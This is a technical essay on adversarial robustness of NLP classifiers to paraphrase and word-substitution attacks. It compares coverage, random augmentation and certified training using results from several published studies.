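**Sufficient likelihood:** when *z* is drawn at random from its permitted range, the generator gives *x̃* an average probability of at least δ.

The necessary-subset condition matters for worst-case robustness because an attacker can pick any member of the set, however rare. Augmentation uses random members, so sufficient likelihood matters there. A generator can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a paraphraser moves a clause to the front of a sentence in only one output in 10,000. Its set contains that kind of change, but 4,000 paraphrases for a training set of 1,000 reviews would probably include no example of it.

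Wong and Kolter's image experiments show how large this gap can be. They trained generators on pairs of original and altered images, then measured how close each generator could come to a real alteration. For rotated and skewed handwritten digits, the error was 0.11 for the best output they could find and 0.54 for an average random one. Random outputs had about six times the error of the best output for common photo defects such as blur, and eight times for changes in lighting. The generators could produce good approximations, but random sampling would rarely find them.

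Neither condition directly rules out members that don't belong. A set of all possible sentences would satisfy the necessary-subset condition perfectly, so a set used for text classification must also be checked to ensure that its members keep the correct label. Text also lacks a good measure of distance, since automatic similarity scores can stay high when a change in word order reverses the meaning.

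A developer could estimate a generator's coverage by asking people to reword a few hundred reviews and counting how many of the rewordings the generator can closely match. The experiments on paraphrase training described so far don't include this measurement, so they offer only indirect evidence of coverage.

### Two sets that overlap

Word-substitution attacks and paraphrase attacks search different sets of sentences. *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) defines one set of each kind. The word-substitution set allows up to *k* changed words, and each new word must have a vector close to that of the word it replaces.

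Their sentence-level set includes any new sentence that passes two tests, however many words have changed. The new sentence's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, must be at most λ times the original's. The sum of its word vectors, excluding very common words, must also point in nearly the same direction as the original's, with a cosine of at least ε.

A headline that Xu and colleagues rewrote from the passive to the active voice shows the difference.

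| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Turkey | is | put | on | track | for | EU | membership |
| Rewrite | EU | puts | Turkey | on | track | for | full | membership |

BERT labelled the original headline as world news and the rewrite as business. The two headlines differ at four word positions, and none of the new words resembles the one it replaced, so the word-substitution set excludes the rewrite even if *k* is large. But the headlines share most of their vocabulary, so their vector sums are close, and the sentence-level set can include the rewrite.

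The sentence-level set doesn't contain all word substitutions either. Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on news articles and counted only the successful attacks that fell inside the sentence-level set. BERT's accuracy was 66.7% with loose limits (λ = 5, ε = 0.90) and 84.0% with strict ones (λ = 2, ε = 0.95). So for about 17 articles in 100, TextFooler fooled BERT with a substitution that met the loose limits but not the strict ones. Milder substitutions can satisfy both definitions, so the sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Even a classifier that resisted every attack in one set would remain untested on part of the other.

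The sentence-level set also includes sentences that change the original's meaning. One of the published attacks turned the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive into a software maker, and BERT changed the story's label from business to technology, which is arguably correct for the new text. Another turned the Eagles' win over the Cleveland Browns into a defeat. Looser limits would cover more real paraphrases but also admit more sentences like these.

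### Why samples miss most of a set

Suppose a review has 20 words, each with four acceptable synonyms. Ten templates give ten variants of the review, while substitution gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, because each word can stay or take one of its four synonyms. A program that tested a million variants per second would need about three years to test them all.

This count exaggerates the problem, because a classifier doesn't have to be trained on every combination. If each swap affected its output independently, 80 examples, one per synonym, might be enough. The difficulty comes from swaps that are harmless alone but change the output together. If the classifier fails only when three particular words take three particular synonyms, a random variant has a (1/5)³, or 0.8%, chance of containing all three. Four random variants have about a 3% chance of including that combination, and 64 have about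 a 40% chance. A word-by-word search like TextFooler's could find it in about a hundred queries.

Jia and colleagues used a set of this kind, in which each word had up to eight near-synonyms. Half of their film reviews had at least 10³¹ variants, and one had 10²⁷¹. For augmentation, they added four random variants of each training review. They compared this with certified training, which reduces a mathematical upper limit on the loss over all the variants of a review.

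The limit comes from interval bound propagation. For each word, the program takes the lowest and highest value of each number in the vectors of the word and all its substitutes. From these ranges it calculates the range of every number in the network's next layer, and so on up to the loss. The top of the final range is at least as high as the loss on the worst combination of substitutes. If even a loss that high would mean the right label, this proves that no combination can fool the classifier.

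The table gives accuracy in per cent under a genetic search for the worst substitutions, and the share of texts for which the proof succeeded. The film-review classifier is a small convolutional network, and the SNLI sentence-pair classifier is even simpler.

| Training | Film reviews, attacked | Film reviews, proved | SNLI, attacked | SNLI, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
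| Random variants added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Certified | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Augmentation drew random variants from a set that included everything the attack could use, and it could have produced any member, so coverage was complete. It still fell 40 points short of certified training on film reviews. If certified training stands in for training on the attack itself, the transfer ratio is (35.2 − 7.9)/(75.0 − 7.9), or 0.41. Reading that ratio as coverage would wrongly suggest that augmentation missed more than half of the set.

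Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 samples per review, but this did not close the gap. On SNLI, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.81. The attack there could change only one short sentence, so the set of possible changes was much smaller and four samples represented it better. The remaining errors also fit the counting argument, since certified training nearly eliminated the failures that required changing many words and augmentation did not.

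Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 89% to 81%. Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training because they considered it too slow. The 40-point gap is therefore between certified training and random sampling, and searching for bad cases during training might have closed part of that gap.

Widening the set by chaining small changes is risky. Jia and colleagues considered treating each word as equivalent to its neighbours, to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. This would have put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A paraphraser that repeatedly rewrites its own output could drift from the original meaning in the same way, even if each rewrite looks harmless.

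### Boxes around rewritten sentences

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring coverage directly. They trained small networks for two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and recognising medical questions. A separate encoder program first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30. Each reduced list marks a point in a 30-dimensional space, where sentences with similar meanings should be near each other.

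The researchers then drew boxes in this space. Some were cubes of a fixed size, each centred on one sentence. Others were the smallest boxes that held a sentence and several edited or rewritten versions of it. The researchers first rotated the space so that the boxes would fit more tightly. They used a program called a verifier to try to prove that the network gave the same label to every point in a box. Separately, they made thousands of new variants by editing the training sentences and counted how many landed in at least one box.

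The table shows the results, in per cent, of running a verifier called ERAN on networks with ordinary training. Polyjuice is a language model that rewrites sentences.

| Boxes | Chatbot, boxes proved | Chatbot, variants inside | Medical, boxes proved | Medical, variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole class | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Large cubes (0.1 wide) | 0.0 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 28.5 |
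| Small cubes (0.01 wide) | 88.7 | 2.0 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
| Around word-level edits | 1.8 | 47.7 | – | – |
| Around Polyjuice rewrites | – | – | 50.1 | 28.7 |

The small cubes were easy to verify but contained almost none of the variants. For medical questions, they contained 10 of 11,209, so a report that gave only the 97.9% proof rate would omit that the guarantees cover almost no new sentences. Making the cubes ten times as wide multiplies their volume by 10³⁰, because the space has 30 dimensions. The large cubes contained many more variants, but the verifier could prove very few of these cubes.

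Boxes around real rewrites offered a better compromise. For medical questions, the Polyjuice boxes contained about as many variants as the large cubes, and ERAN proved ten times as many of the boxes as of the cubes. Marabou, a more precise verifier, narrowed the difference, proving 61.6% of the Polyjuice boxes and 38.0% of the cubes. For chatbot questions, the boxes around word-level edits contained nearly half of the variants, but even Marabou could prove only 11.7% of those boxes.

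The figures for variants inside the boxes include boxes that the verifier could not prove. For example, the large chatbot cubes held 38.5% of the variants, but ERAN proved none of those cubes. The share of variants inside proved boxes would be more useful, and it could be far lower. The test variants were typos and word edits, plus Polyjuice rewrites for the medical questions, so they came from the same kinds of tool as the boxes. More than half still fell outside the boxes built from edits or rewrites. Rewordings by people might fall outside more often, but these tests did not include any.

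### Good transfer without good coverage

Casadio and colleagues also trained networks on one kind of box and tried to verify them on other kinds, which gives another table of transfer results. In box training, a search finds the point in each box where the network does worst, and the network trains on that point. For comparison, they trained other networks with the same kinds of edited sentences added as ordinary examples. The figures are the percentages of medical-question boxes that Marabou could verify.

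| Training | Large cubes | Character-edit boxes | Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Character edits as extra examples | 1.1 | 37.1 | 49.7 |
| Polyjuice rewrites as extra examples | 5.8 | 39.0 | 38.2 |
| Character-edit boxes | 51.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Polyjuice boxes | 57.5 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| Large cubes | 62.6 | 79.3 | 66.2 |

Training on Polyjuice boxes raised the proof rate for character-edit boxes by 17.9 points, while training on character-edit boxes themselves raised it by 13.6 points, giving a transfer ratio of 1.32. Transfer therefore doesn't measure coverage, because if it did, Polyjuice would have to produce nearly every kind of typo.

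Smoothing could be a simpler explanation for most of the apparent transfer from Polyjuice. Training on boxes of any shape seems to make the network's output change more slowly around each training sentence. The cubes contain no information about typos or rewording, yet training on them raised the proof rate for character-edit boxes by 15.3 points, a ratio of 1.13. Smoothing may also explain why the reward model trained on paraphrases improved on unrelated changes such as stray quotation marks.

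Smoothing may not explain everything. Training on cubes gained 4.7 points on the Polyjuice boxes, while training on the boxes themselves gained 20.7, so the actual rewrites seem to have mattered there. But ERAN proved slightly more Polyjuice boxes for the cube-trained network than for the one trained on Polyjuice boxes. Smoothing may also matter more in this experiment than for a typical classifier, because the encoder has already turned both typos and rewrites into shifts of the same 30 numbers.

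The results in the table also depend heavily on the training method. Polyjuice rewrites raised the proof rate for character-edit boxes from 64.0% to 81.9% when the network trained on the worst points in the boxes, but lowered it to 39.0% when the network trained on the rewrites as extra examples. The generator was the same both times, so differences in coverage can't explain the opposite results. A lower proof rate doesn't necessarily mean that more sentences fool the network, since most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence.

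A network can also become smoother by giving nearly everything the same label. In a later experiment with a larger encoder, box training raised the share of identity questions the network recognised from 87.3% to 99.8%, but the share of flagged questions that were really about identity fell from 96.7% to 60.2%. If half the test questions were about identity, as in the full dataset, the network must have flagged about 83% of all test questions.

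### Variety in the training changes

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied sentences that people had edited as little as possible to change the correct label. Turning "eating" into "drinking", for example, can make a true description of a picture false. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the baseline used the same number of unedited ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on SNLI sentence pairs, averaged over five seeds.

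| Trained on | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but lowered it by 14 points on negation. Joshi and He explain this with a simple statistical model. If every label change in the training data comes from one kind of edit, the classifier learns to rely only on the edited part of the sentence, ignoring other words that also matter. They prove that editing too few of the meaningful features can make a classifier perform worse than it would with no augmentation.

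Paraphrases work differently because they change the wording but keep the label. A classifier trained on them learns to give less weight to whatever varies. If the generator never varies some surface cue, the classifier can keep relying on it, but the training does not reward relying on it more. The losses in the table therefore may not occur with paraphrase training.

The benefit of variety is more likely to carry over. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, a dataset the model had not trained on. Adding more edited examples without new types of edit helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, the same number of unedited ones did better. For a developer using four paraphrases per sentence, this suggests taking one from each of four generators instead of four from one. *CORE* (2022) adds variety in another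 way, by finding naturally written sentences in a large collection and having a language model use them to make its edits.

Transfer is a poor measure of coverage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, training on word replacements raised accuracy on phrase replacements by 11.8 points, while training on phrase replacements raised it by only 6.6. The transfer ratio, which is the first gain divided by the second, is 1.78. Most phrase replacements are not word replacements, so this ratio can't be the share of phrase replacements that are also word replacements.

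### Making transfer better evidence

Poor transfer is better evidence of a generator's poor coverage when the classifier has clearly learned to withstand new attacks from that generator. Otherwise, weak training explains the result just as well. CAT-Gen offers some of the better evidence, because training on its rewrites brought a large gain against those rewrites and almost none against word substitutions. Yoo and Qi found that training on back-translation transferred weakly to word substitution, but this result is harder to interpret because they did not test whether the trained classifiers could withstand back-translation itself.

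When training on paraphrases protects a classifier against a new attack, the protection may come from general smoothing of the classifier. To test this, a developer could train another copy with random shifts to its word vectors, strong enough to give the same protection against the paraphraser's own attacks. If the paraphrase-trained copy still does better against the new attack, the extra gain probably comes from the paraphrases. None of the paraphrase experiments described so far includes this control.

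If the paraphraser is built on a language model, the developer can avoid this problem by directly calculating the probability the model assigns to a human-written paraphrase, given the original sentence. Comparing these probabilities with those of the model's own outputs would show whether it tends to paraphrase as people do, which is close to Wong and Kolter's sufficient-likelihood condition. The comparison would also show which kinds of rewording the model rarely produces.

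Human rewordings matter because a classifier's performance on artificial attacks may poorly predict its performance in ordinary use. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) note in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that few researchers have examined whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to naturally occurring ones. They cite work on images in which robustness to artificial changes gave little or no protection against natural ones.

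### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the right answer on every member of a perturbation set. For a small set, a developer can prove this by running the classifier on every member. If SCPN makes ten paraphrases of a review and the classifier labels them all correctly, no attack limited to those ten can succeed. For the huge sets that word substitution creates, interval bounds can provide the proof without a search. Jia and colleagues checked 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds this way, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

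Testing a classifier with a generator that samples at random usually gives only a statistical guarantee. If 300 random paraphrases of a review all receive the right label, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the generator's paraphrases of that review would fool the classifier. This is enough protection when a user rewords a sentence once, but not when an attacker can try many paraphrases.

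Each certificate applies to one input and covers only the paraphrases in the set used for the proof. The proof succeeded for 74.2% of the film reviews in the test set, and a new review needs its own check. The certificate may not hold for paraphrases from a new template, a different prompt or an updated version of the generator. Iyyer and colleagues similarly limited the gain they claimed to their own templates.

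Separate certificates for two sets of changes, such as reorderings and synonym swaps, don't cover combinations of those changes. A classifier might correctly label every reordering of the sentence about the suffering child, and every version with synonyms swapped in, but still fail on "in watching the child suffer, there is no enjoyment", which combines both changes. With ten structures and five choices for each of 20 words, there are up to 10 × 5²⁰ combinations, most of which neither certificate covers.

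The most serious gap is that most certificates prove only that the classifier's answer stays the same. They assume that the generator preserved the correct label. Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in a proved box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets the new one wrong.

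Two people judged 50 of Vicuna's rewrites of sentences from the chatbot dataset. One found that 20% no longer fit their original label, and the other found 24%. They often disagreed about which rewrites were wrong, so even human judges need a clear definition of each label to decide which sentences a certificate should cover.
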